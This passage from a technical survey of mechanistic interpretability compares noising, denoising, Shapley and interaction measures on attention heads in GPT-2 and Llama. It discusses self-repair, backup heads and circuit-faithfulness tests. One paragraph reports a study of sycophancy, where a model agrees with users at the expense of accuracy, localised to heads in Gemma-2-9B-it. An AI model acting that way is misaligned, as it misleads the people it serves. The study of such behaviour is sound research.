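Neither the Sobol indices nor the Shapley values distinguish an AND from an OR, whether there are two parts or three. A part with a Shapley value of 1/3 could be indispensable, have two perfect substitutes, or break ties between the other two.

Noising gives the same effect to an independent part and to a part of an AND. It gives 0 to a part of an OR, as it does to an idle part. Denoising can't distinguish the additive function, the OR and the XOR, and it gives 0 to every part of an AND. Reporting both effects distinguishes the four two-part functions. However, parts of a two-way and a three-way AND still get the same pair of effects, and a voter in a majority of three gets 0 from both methods, like an idle part.

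Of the five measures that score single parts, only the total Sobol index is positive in every row, so it is the safest for ruling parts out. The interaction terms differ in every row, but they require the score of every coalition.

### The same heads measured from both ends

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the noising and denoising effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the clean prompt's template with newly drawn names, none of them repeated. The table shows eight heads, with effects in points of logit difference. The last column is the mean of the two effects, which is the head's Shapley value in a two-player game against its bypass. The study doesn't report this mean, but it can be calculated from the published figures.

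| Head | Group | Denoising | Noising | Interaction | Mean of the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1.43 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 0.31 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 | 0.60 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 0.30 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 | 0.60 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 | 0.55 |
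| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | +0.451 | 0.23 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 | −1.43 |

Head 9.9 behaves much like part of an OR. Restoring it in the corrupted run adds more than two and a half points, the largest denoising effect of any head, but corrupting it in the clean run removes only 0.294. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 behave like parts of an AND. Restoring either one alone has almost no effect, but corrupting either one removes more than a point.

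Averaging hides a difference between heads 10.0 and 8.6. Both have a mean of 0.60, but 10.0 gets more of it from denoising than from noising, while 8.6 gets all of it from noising. Corrupting 8.6 does about three times as much damage as corrupting 10.0.

Head 9.6 comes closest to the XOR, because the sign of its effect depends on the rest of the model. Restoring it in the corrupted run raises the score by about a point, yet corrupting it in the clean run also raises the score, by about half a point.

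These figures are averages across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so a head's average doesn't reliably predict its effect on a particular sentence.

### Which heads each ranking leaves out

Going by the ranks that Vaidyanathan and colleagues list, selecting the 26 heads with the highest noising effects would recover 19 of the 26 heads in the circuit, and selecting the 26 with the highest denoising effects would recover 14. Together, the two selections would recover 23. The missing three, 10.7, 11.10 and 11.2, lower the score in both tests and so rank near the bottom of both lists.

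Noising does badly on name movers and their backups. Wang and colleagues wrote that four of the eight backups (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave like ordinary name movers. These four rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. Name mover 9.9 drops from 1st to 12th, and name mover 9.6 from 2nd to 142nd.

Denoising does badly on the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in its top 26. Denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high, in 19th place, and puts the others between 32nd and 139th. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that these heads have nothing to detect when the prompt has no repeated name, and that their contribution depends on later heads.

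The choice of score probably adds to the problem. The score compares "Mary" with "John", but the corrupted prompt normally contains neither name. An induction head carries information about repetition and position, so restoring it could at most steer the name movers towards one of the new names. Restoring head 9.9 is different, because its clean output already contains "Mary". A head can therefore have a low denoising effect in this experiment because it doesn't carry the answer itself, even if the answer depends on that head.

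### What pairs of heads add

Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted heads two at a time in the clean run to separate a head's relations with the different parts of its bypass. They tested each S-inhibition head with each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. In all 36 pairs, the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the two single losses. This is the sign of synergy, because the heads act in sequence and corrupting one leaves the other less to contribute. The effect was largest for heads 8.6 and 5.5, whose single losses of 1.214 and 1.082 sum to 2.296, while their joint loss was about 1.79.

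The S-inhibition heads have the opposite relation with the two negative name movers. Corrupting 8.6 causes a loss of 1.214 and corrupting 10.7 causes a gain of 1.249, so an additive model predicts almost no change when both are corrupted. The actual loss is about 0.6. This pair is redundant by the sign convention, but neither head can replace the other. Head 10.7 lowers the score of the name that the name movers promote. When 8.6 is corrupted, there is less to lower, and the harm from 10.7 falls by half.

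Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both interact positively with their bypasses, but their interactions with head 8.6 have opposite signs. Classifying heads by the sign of their bypass interaction would therefore put these two in the same category. Only the pair experiment shows that one feeds 8.6 while the other counteracts its effect.

### Self-repair and its history

In self-repair, later components change their behaviour to make up for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues documented it in 2022, when they ablated the name movers and found other heads doing the copying instead. McGrath and colleagues reported it as the "Hydra effect" in 2023. Gong and colleagues' history of self-repair also includes copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2024. A copy-suppressing head, such as head 10.7, lowers the score of a word that earlier components already favour, so it lowers it less when those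 components are missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution instead of a narrow set of prompts. Later components generally restored only part of the head's direct effect, but the amount varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Head 9.6 may be an example of such overcorrection, because the model does better on average when that head is corrupted.

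Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair, neither of which needs a dedicated backup head. One is layer normalisation. Removing a head can shrink the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up every remaining contribution. The other is a sparse set of neurons whose response they call anti-erasure. It is still unclear why self-repair happens. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer may refine a running prediction of the next token, so later layers would naturally correct some of the damage from earlier ones.

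### How much the backups do

Gong and colleagues measured self-repair in the indirect object circuit with zero ablation. The intact model had a logit difference of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven together causes a loss 1.9 times the sum of their single losses. The redundancy is between the two groups, because removing both causes a loss 0.72 greater than the two group losses combined. A search within either group would not have found redundancy, since each group's joint loss is slightly below the sum of its members' single losses.

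The researchers also measured what each group of heads wrote directly towards the right name, before and after they removed the name movers.

| Direct contribution | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups gained 1.11 points and the other heads gained 1.16, so about half of the compensation came from outside the backup group. The negative name movers probably account for much of that half. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the name movers, the effect of head 10.7, a negative name mover, changed from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of the compensation may therefore come from negative name movers doing less harm.

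To check that the backups' response supports the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 points the backups had gained, perhaps because other heads compensated in turn.

### Finding the backups

Conditional co-ablation ranks heads by how much their effect grows once the name movers are removed. It scored 0.941 at ranking the eight documented backup heads above other heads, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the standard attribution methods that Gong and colleagues applied to the intact model, a gradient-based one, scored 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal scored 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from subtracting their effect before it.

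The choice of heads to remove also matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the model's output, and their depth. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of about 0.40. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688, and removing the induction heads gave 0.359. These results are good evidence that the method detects a response to the loss of the name movers in particular, since equally severe damage elsewhere doesn't produce the same response.

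Layer normalisation doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers fixed its denominators at their values in the intact model, the score rose to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to a negative value. Normalisation evidently makes many heads look slightly more important after a removal, which makes the real backups harder to identify.

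A ranking with a high score can still mix other heads in with the backups. Of the eight backups among the 141 candidates, only four ranked in the top eight and about six in the top twenty. Some much simpler measurements scored as well. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93 without any ablation, and ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name scored 0.96. The second measurement requires knowing what a name mover does, and neither shows that a head responds to the loss of the name movers.

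The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by knocking out the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attended to the right name and could copy it, but contributed little to the output. Three of them were documented backups. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

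### Whether all eight are backups

Some of the documented backups may not actually be backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of noising each one before and after corrupting all three name movers.

| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Change after corrupting them |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.596 |
| 10.2 | +0.052 | +0.260 |
| 10.6 | +0.177 | +0.097 |
| 11.9 | +0.045 | +0.066 |
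| 9.7 | +0.336 | +0.028 |
| 10.1 | +0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.10 | +0.113 | −0.015 |

Heads 10.1, 9.0 and 10.10 hardly change, although they were among the four that most resembled name movers. They also have negative interactions with their bypasses, which would ordinarily suggest that something else can perform their function, but the name movers don't seem to be what performs it.

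The original selection rule may explain why they were on the list. Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, then chose heads whose direct effect exceeded 2% of the logit difference. A head that contributes the same amount before and after the knockout can pass that test, but identifying a backup requires showing that its effect grew.

Head 11.2 changes the most. It harms the answer in the intact model but helps it once all three name movers are removed. Its interaction with 9.9 alone, the strongest name mover, is only 0.008, so an experimenter who removed just 9.9 and looked for heads that responded would have missed 11.2.

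### Every combination of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads from five groups and scored all 1,024 combinations of them. They used 30 prompts in each of five repetitions. They replaced an ablated head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, and let the model's other 134 heads run normally.

In their results, a coalition lists the heads that are working, since the appendix specifies that heads outside it get the average output. The results fit this reading, because adding an S-inhibition head to the empty coalition improves the score. If coalitions listed the ablated heads, that result would mean that ablating an S-inhibition head improves the score. Listing the ablated heads would also turn every gain in a head's three-part profile into a loss, swapping the minimum and maximum and making redundancy look like synergy. It would not change the interaction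 of a pair, because that formula gives the same value when on and off are swapped.

| Head | Group | Gain alone | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
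| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

The four S-inhibition heads and heads 5.5 and 3.0 have positive uniqueness, so each improves the average score whichever of the other nine heads are working. Each name mover lowers the average score for at least one combination of the other heads, probably because it may copy "John" instead of "Mary" when no S-inhibition heads are working to guide it.

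Head 9.6 again stands out, since adding it can lower the score by as much as 1.2 points. Aghilar and colleagues connect this with the backup name movers, but Wang and colleagues classed 9.6 as one of the three primary name movers. The drop fits better with the noising result, where corrupting 9.6 in the clean run improved the score.

Standard activation patching would have found heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, which rank 10th, 12th and 7th of 144 under ordinary noising from the intact model. Aghilar and colleagues also describe these heads as nearly invisible to activation patching because their gains alone are small or negative, but those gains start from a model in which all ten heads are ablated. The experiment does show that the three heads depend on others.

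The researchers also averaged the synergy and redundancy of pairs by group.

| Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers with each other | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| S-inhibition heads with each other | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction with S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token with S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction with previous token | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate token with induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

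Aghilar and colleagues' figures show more synergy than redundancy among both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, although their captions describe pairs within a group as mainly redundant. The clearest redundancy is between heads 3.0 and 5.5, which deliver much the same signal by different routes.

Extending the analysis to 26 heads changes the results slightly. Redundancy among the name movers is 0.236 and synergy is 0.203, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the extension counts 10.10 as a fourth name mover. The pairings of duplicate-token and induction heads also become mixed, with a synergy of 0.198 and a redundancy of 0.244. Whether the name movers are redundant with each other seems to depend on which heads the analysis includes.

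### Comparing the three studies

The studies use the same model and task, but their experiments differ in ways that affect the numbers.

| | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Aghilar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Activation from a paired prompt with new names | Zero | Average over prompts with three different names |
| Prompts | 1,000 pairs | Four sets of 96 | Five sets of 30 |
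| Starting points | Clean run and corrupted run | Intact model and model without name movers | Every combination of ten heads |
| A head added alone | Has its output from the clean run | Not tested | Recomputes from its current input |

Aghilar and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues agree on the overall structure of the circuit. Both found clear synergy between the induction and S-inhibition heads. Ablating name movers and backups one at a time also causes similarly small losses whether their activations are replaced with zeros or resampled. The name movers' losses sum to 0.30 with zeros and about 0.20 with resampled activations, and the backups' losses sum to 0.37 with zeros and 0.45 with resampled activations.

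The reversal in 10.7 also appears in more than one study. In the 26-head extension, Aghilar and colleagues found that 10.7 raises the score by 1.05 when added alone and lowers it by 2.02 in its worst context. Their profile lists this range as a redundancy of 3.07, the highest of any head. As with 10.7 and 8.6 above, the label is misleading, because the head's effect depends on what there is to suppress and no other head duplicates its work.

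The two studies' results for heads added alone are not comparable, because one inserts a head's saved output and the other lets the head recompute it. Head 9.9 gains 2.575 points in the first study and loses 0.052 in the second. Vaidyanathan and colleagues insert its output from the clean run, where the S-inhibition heads have already directed it to "Mary". Aghilar and colleagues let it recompute with those heads ablated, so they cannot direct it. Head 8.6 shows the reverse, with −0.021 in the first study and +0.467 in the second. Inserting its output does not help when the prompt lacks "Mary". In the second study, both names are still present, and the backup heads, which are not among the ten, can use its signal. Reports of a head's effect alone therefore need to state which method was used.

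The studies also include different heads, which adds to the difficulty. Aghilar and colleagues' extension has 26 heads, as the original circuit does, but it leaves out 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9 and adds 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6. It therefore provides no evidence about 10.2, the head that changed second most, after 11.2, when the name movers failed. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking under four replacements, but they report only how well it recovered all eight backups. It is still unknown whether 10.1, 9.0 and 10.10 would respond to the loss of the name movers under zero or mean ablation.

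## How common interactions are and what it costs to find them

If most components of a network act almost independently, a researcher can ablate them one at a time, and the choice between the four views hardly matters in practice. The indirect object circuit has many interactions, but it covers only a few dozen heads in a small model. Evidence from other models is mixed, partly because searching for interactions takes a lot of computation and most studies test only a few.

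### What each kind of score costs

The experiments in *ProxySPEX* give a realistic estimate of how long it takes to score one coalition. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, testing one set of ablated heads on 120 history questions took about 1.7 seconds on an H100 GPU. The table uses that figure to estimate computing time for the 96 heads in three of the model's layers and for all 1,024 heads.

| Measurement | Runs for n heads | 96 heads | 1,024 heads | Time for 1,024 heads |
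|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | n | 96 | 1,024 | 29 minutes |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 100n | 9,600 | 102,400 | 2 days |
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 4,560 | 523,776 | 10 days |
| Every trio | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 142,880 | 178 million | 10 years |
| Every combination | 2ⁿ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ | out of reach |

The number of groups with up to d members grows roughly as n^d, where n is the number of heads, so with 1,024 heads, going from pairs to trios takes about 340 times as much computation.

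Shapley values are practical to compute because a random sample of orders gives a good estimate. Each order takes n runs and yields one marginal contribution for every head. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In a two-part AND, for example, each part contributes either 0 or 1, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05, and halving that error takes 400 orders. But the resulting averages don't show which heads interact.

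### How SPEX uses sparsity

SPEX, a 2025 method by some of the same researchers, avoids scoring every group by assuming that only a few groups matter. It looks for the large Fourier coefficients of the score, whose squares gave the variance shares in the first view. Among 100 inputs there are about 75 million groups of five, but SPEX needs only about 20,000 runs to find the important interactions up to that size. It relies on a sparse Fourier transform, which works roughly like this:

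1. Derive all n switches from a small number b of shared coins, so that there are only 2^b masks to run.
2. Transform the 2^b scores. Each result is a sum of coefficients from many groups that these masks cannot tell apart. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.
3. Repeat the runs with chosen switches reversed in every mask. Reversing component i changes the sign of a coefficient only if its group contains i, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group.
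4. Repeat with other ways of deriving the switches. Subtract each identified coefficient from the new sums that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own.

Suppose one sum contains only the coefficient for the pair A and C. Reversing only A's switch or only C's flips the sum's sign, but reversing only B's leaves it unchanged. An error-correcting code keeps the number of reversals small and allows for noise in the scores.

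### How ProxySPEX uses hierarchy

ProxySPEX adds the assumption that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a group has a large coefficient, its subgroups usually do too. With this assumption, it needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to make equally accurate predictions.

1. Turn each component on or off by a fair coin, run the model and record the score. For 96 heads, the experiments used 5,000 masks.
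2. Train gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the score from the switches. Each tree splits the masks by whether one component is on, then splits each part again. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which takes no further runs of the model. At a split on component i, the average of the two branches gives the coefficients of groups without i. Half their difference gives the coefficients of groups with i.
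4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in tests on text and images. Re-estimate them by regression if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

For an AND of A and B, the tree can split on A first. The branch with A off is always 0. The branch with A on depends on B and equals 1/2 + z/2, where z is +1 if B is on and −1 if it is off. Averaging the two branches gives a constant term of 1/4 and a coefficient of 1/4 for B. Subtracting the off branch from the on branch and halving the result gives coefficients of 1/4 for A and 1/4 for the pair. Standard formulas convert these coefficients into Shapley values, Banzhaf values or any of the interaction indices.

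The evidence for hierarchy comes from film reviews and captioned images. When the researchers removed one member from a group with one of the largest coefficients, the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time, on average. These groups consisted of words and image patches, so the result doesn't show that attention heads interact the same way.

Pure parity completely violates the hierarchy assumption. In an XOR of two heads, splitting the masks on either head leaves the same average score in both halves, so a tree built by choosing the most useful next split is no more likely to split on either head than on an irrelevant one. *ProxySPEX* confirms the problem in a simulation with ten random groups of five, where only the full groups had an effect. The trees predicted this function poorly. SPEX doesn't need hierarchy, and parity suits it well because all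 the variance is in one coefficient.

A strict hierarchy isn't always necessary, though. A majority vote among three heads has coefficients for each head and for the trio but none for the pairs. Trees can still learn it, because splitting on any one head improves the prediction and leaves an AND of the other two in one branch and an OR of them in the other.

Sparsity can also fail for very simple circuits. If a behaviour needs all ten heads in a chain, it has only one interaction term, but all 1,024 of its Fourier coefficients have the same size, 1/1,024, so none stands out. Random masks keep the whole chain intact about once in 1,024 runs, so the behaviour would work in only about five of 5,000 runs. A ten-way parity has the reverse pattern, with one Fourier coefficient besides the constant and 1,023 interaction terms. Whether a function is sparse therefore depends on whether it is written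 in interaction terms or Fourier coefficients.

### Interactions among heads in Llama

The strongest evidence that interactions matter in a larger model comes from ProxySPEX's test on attention heads in three groups of layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32). For each group, the researchers zeroed random sets of its 96 heads and measured accuracy on the 120 history questions. They fitted ProxySPEX and a linear model without interactions to the same 5,000 results, then used each to choose which heads to keep. On 111 new questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with the linear model at every level of pruning, in all three groups. They also beat the best of 5,000 random choices of heads.

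In the fitted functions, interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in deeper layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. These heads can't receive each other's output, so they must interact through whatever processes their combined output.

But part of this effect may come from how the experiment was done. After zeroing some heads in a layer, the researchers scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, doubling it if half the heads were left. A head's contribution then depends on how many others in its layer are on, even if the rest of the network is linear. Measuring accuracy can also create interactions, because an answer changes only when the logits cross a threshold. Neither problem obviously explains why interactions grow with depth, but both make the absolute size of the interactions hard to interpret. The pruning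 result is more secure, since modelling interactions led to better choices on new questions.

With only 96 heads, the same budget would have been enough to ablate all 4,560 pairs directly, which would show how each pair interacts while the other 94 heads work normally. Random masks cover many more contexts and can reveal interactions among larger groups, which is useful for pruning, but they provide less information about the intact model.

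### Treating interactions as noise

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, assume that a few attention heads matter for each task and that their effects roughly add up. They zero random sets of heads, measure accuracy after each ablation, and fit a linear model with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Removing the heads with the most negative weights hurts accuracy most. If k of N heads matter, compressed sensing theory suggests that the number of ablations needs to grow only as k·log(N/k), which can be much smaller than N. Any interactions between heads go into the error term.

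Zeroing five heads selected in this way, with a search of 300 runs, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems by 41.1 points. Zeroing five heads that ProxySPEX selected with 500 runs lowered it by 41.9 points. Bair and colleagues conclude that such heads can be found without modelling interactions.

The comparison supports that narrow conclusion but isn't a fair test of ProxySPEX, which had 500 runs instead of its usual 5,000. ProxySPEX also searched only layers 14–16, while the linear method searched all 1,024 heads. Those three layers include heads 15.13 and 16.21, which together account for a drop of about 35 points, so the restriction probably helped ProxySPEX. More importantly, the test measures how well each method finds a few strong heads, not how well it predicts the effects of new combinations. The results are also noisy. With 100 runs, the linear method's five heads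 caused a drop of 48.4 points in one comparison and 34.1 in another.

Another result from the same study suggests that interactions do matter. Bair and colleagues also tried two searches that ablate heads one at a time. The single-pass search tests each head once and picks the five whose removal does the most damage. The greedy search removes the head whose loss does the most damage, retests the rest with that head gone, and repeats until it has five. If the effects added up, both searches would choose the same heads. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, after zeroing the five heads that each method chose.

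| Task | Greedy search, 5,120 runs | Single pass, 1,024 runs | Linear method, 100–200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

The greedy search did better on all four tasks, by almost 28 points on swearing. Some heads evidently become important only after others are removed, as backups do. The linear method nearly matched the greedy search on swearing even though it assumes no interactions, probably because its masks remove many heads at once, so a backup is sometimes tested while the head it backs up is missing. Like a Banzhaf value, the fitted weight averages a head's effect over many contexts. A linear model fitted to random masks can therefore find heads that single ablations miss, although it doesn't show why they matter.

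### Pairs of neurons

The best evidence that interactions are small comes from individual neurons. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for MLP neurons that influence how a chat model begins its reply. They ablated all 105 pairs of the top 15 neurons in each of four models and compared each pair's joint effect with the sum of its two single effects. In Qwen3-4B, the average discrepancy was about 2% of the joint effect, among pairs where at least one neuron had a measurable effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 6% for pairs in the same layer and 26% for pairs in different layers. In the other two models, the single effects were too small to measure reliably.

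Neurons in the same layer can have non-additive effects, because later layers can respond nonlinearly to their combined output. Liu and colleagues overlook this when they argue that the effects must be exactly additive because ablating one neuron doesn't change another's activation. Seven of the Llama neurons were in the model's last layer, where only the final normalisation remains, so it is not surprising that their effects were nearly additive.

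The researchers also measured interactions directly, in 184 pairs of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B. For each of 16 prompts, they added up all the interactions and compared the total with what the single-neuron effects left unexplained. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, so the researchers describe the interactions as noise. These low correlations don't mean that the interactions were zero, and with 16 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.6.

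Even very small pair interactions can add up. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute 0.01 to a sum, and the score is the square of that sum, so the intact score is 1. Ablating one neuron lowers the score by 0.0199, and ablating two lowers it by 0.0396. The additive prediction for the pair is 0.0398, about half a percent too high. But the 100 single losses add up to 1.99, while ablating all the neurons lowers the score by 1. Testing pairs would therefore show almost perfect additivity, even though the additive prediction for the whole group is nearly twice the true loss.

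The curvature bound from the third view explains why interactions look negligible between small parts. Halving the size of two components' outputs roughly halves their separate effects but quarters their interaction. However, the number of pairs grows fast enough as the parts get smaller to make up for this. Interactions can therefore be small between neurons and still be large between heads or layers, which are much bigger parts. A researcher who plans to ablate a whole group should compare the joint loss with the sum of the single losses, which takes only one more run than the single ablations.

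### Which side of the sum means redundancy

Several studies have ablated components separately and together, but some use "redundancy" to mean that the joint damage is less than the sum of the individual damages. In the convention used here, that is synergy, which is typical of components in a chain. Backup components instead produce joint damage greater than the sum.

The table restates the main results in the convention used here, where the interaction is the sum of the single losses minus the joint loss. The studies use different units, so only the signs are comparable.

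| Components ablated | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Interaction | Reading here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet classifier: heads 0.1 and 1.3 | 3.01 | 2.57 | +0.44 | Synergy |
| AlphaMed-8B: heads and MLP neurons | 7.63 | 5.82 | +1.81 | Synergy |
| BioMed-L3: heads and MLP neurons | 3.82 | 3.46 | +0.36 | Synergy |
| AFM-OpenMed: heads and MLP neurons | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.12 | Redundancy |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than: MLPs 1 and 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 | −0.22 | Redundancy |

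The jet classifier is a small transformer that decides whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, ablated all 15 pairs of heads in a six-head circuit. Head 0.1, in the first layer, had positive interactions of 0.31 to 0.44 with each of the four circuit heads in later layers. This fits their account of the circuit, in which head 0.1 supplies a signal that the later heads pass on, better than it fits their description of the interactions as redundancy. The other seven cross-layer pairs were close to independent, with interactions between −0.02 and +0.18.

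The much more striking interactions reported for the four same-layer pairs, up to +1.51, are probably an error. Rai and Ganguly report sums which imply that ablating head 0.1 alone does about 1.51 of damage and ablating head 0.2 alone does 0.73. Yet the reported damage from ablating both is also 0.73. In all four pairs, the joint damage equals the damage from the less important head alone, to within rounding. The simplest explanation is that the experiment ablated only one head of each pair, in which case these results don't measure interaction.

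The three medical models in the table come from *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, which tested six. Four had positive interactions, one of them only +0.007, and two had negative ones. Each figure is a single measurement. In AlphaMed-8B, ablating the heads alone caused a loss of 5.56, so there may have been little left for the second ablation to damage. This would produce a positive interaction even if the heads and neurons had no particular relationship.

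The last row comes from the Greater-Than experiment in the third view, where a neighbouring pair, MLPs 0 and 1, was synergistic instead.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B-it. They describe heads 22.9 and 22.3 as synergistic because ablating both does much more damage than ablating either one. However, this would also be true of two independent heads. The sign of the interaction depends on how the joint damage compares with the sum of the damage from ablating each head separately. If the joint damage is greater, the heads are redundant in the sense used here.

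Jain and colleagues call a second set of heads redundant because ablating another head from the set adds little damage. They suggest that these heads compensate for one another, but if they did, ablating a head would do more damage after another had been ablated than it would alone. If the added damage is smaller than the damage from ablating that head alone, the interaction is positive, and the heads may form a chain or all be needed for the same result.

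### Why compiled models can mislead

The third view described models compiled by Tracr. Of these, 99 of 129 show essentially no interaction because the compiler keeps their variables apart. Training doesn't impose this separation, so a component in a trained model may apply one nonlinear function to a mixture of many signals.

In the 99 models without interaction, each component gets the same score from noising as from denoising. A benchmark built from these models would rate the two methods equally, although they can rank heads very differently in a trained model. It would also give no advantage to a method that looks for interactions, even if that method worked well. Only the other 30 could reveal these differences between methods, so a benchmark should report results on them separately.

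## What a claim that a circuit explains a behaviour can rest on

Researchers usually score components to pick out a circuit and claim that it explains a behaviour. The claim can mean that these components are enough to produce the behaviour, that the model needs them, that no other components are involved, or that they work together in a particular way. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. In an OR of two parts, for example, each part is enough by itself, so the model can lose either one and still produce the behaviour.

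| Claim | Experiment | Scores that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| These components are enough | Ablate everything else | Denoising effects |
| The model needs them | Ablate only these | Noising effects |
| There are no others | Ablate these, then test what is left | Conditional effects; total Sobol indices of the components left out |
| They work together in this way | Alter single paths and combinations | Path patching; interaction terms |

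Shapley values are missing from the table because they don't settle any of the four. They can't even distinguish an AND from an OR.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues turned the first three claims into tests. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and let F(M) be the same average for the intact model M. A backslash means "without", so M∖K is the model with the components in K ablated.

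- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- Completeness requires |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit, so that the model and the circuit respond alike to the same damage.
- Minimality requires that, for each component in the circuit, there is some set K of other circuit components after whose removal losing that component changes the score a lot.

Their 26 heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the intact score of 3.56.

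Faithfulness isn't enough when either of two parts, A or B, can produce the behaviour alone (an OR). A circuit containing only A scores 1, like the full model, so it is perfectly faithful. But if we ablate A in both, the model still scores 1 because of B, while the circuit scores 0. The completeness test detects this difference. For a similar reason, the minimality test first ablates a set K of other parts, because a part with a substitute may matter only once that substitute is gone.

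A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, so researchers test a sample. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual procedure as randomly ablating circuit components. Because a small sample can mislead, some researchers instead remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the behaviour fails. Chen and colleagues define completeness this way, but the test measures whether the model needs the circuit. If a behaviour depends on a chain of ten necessary heads, a circuit containing only one of them would pass despite omitting the other nine.

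### A faithfulness test is one joint ablation

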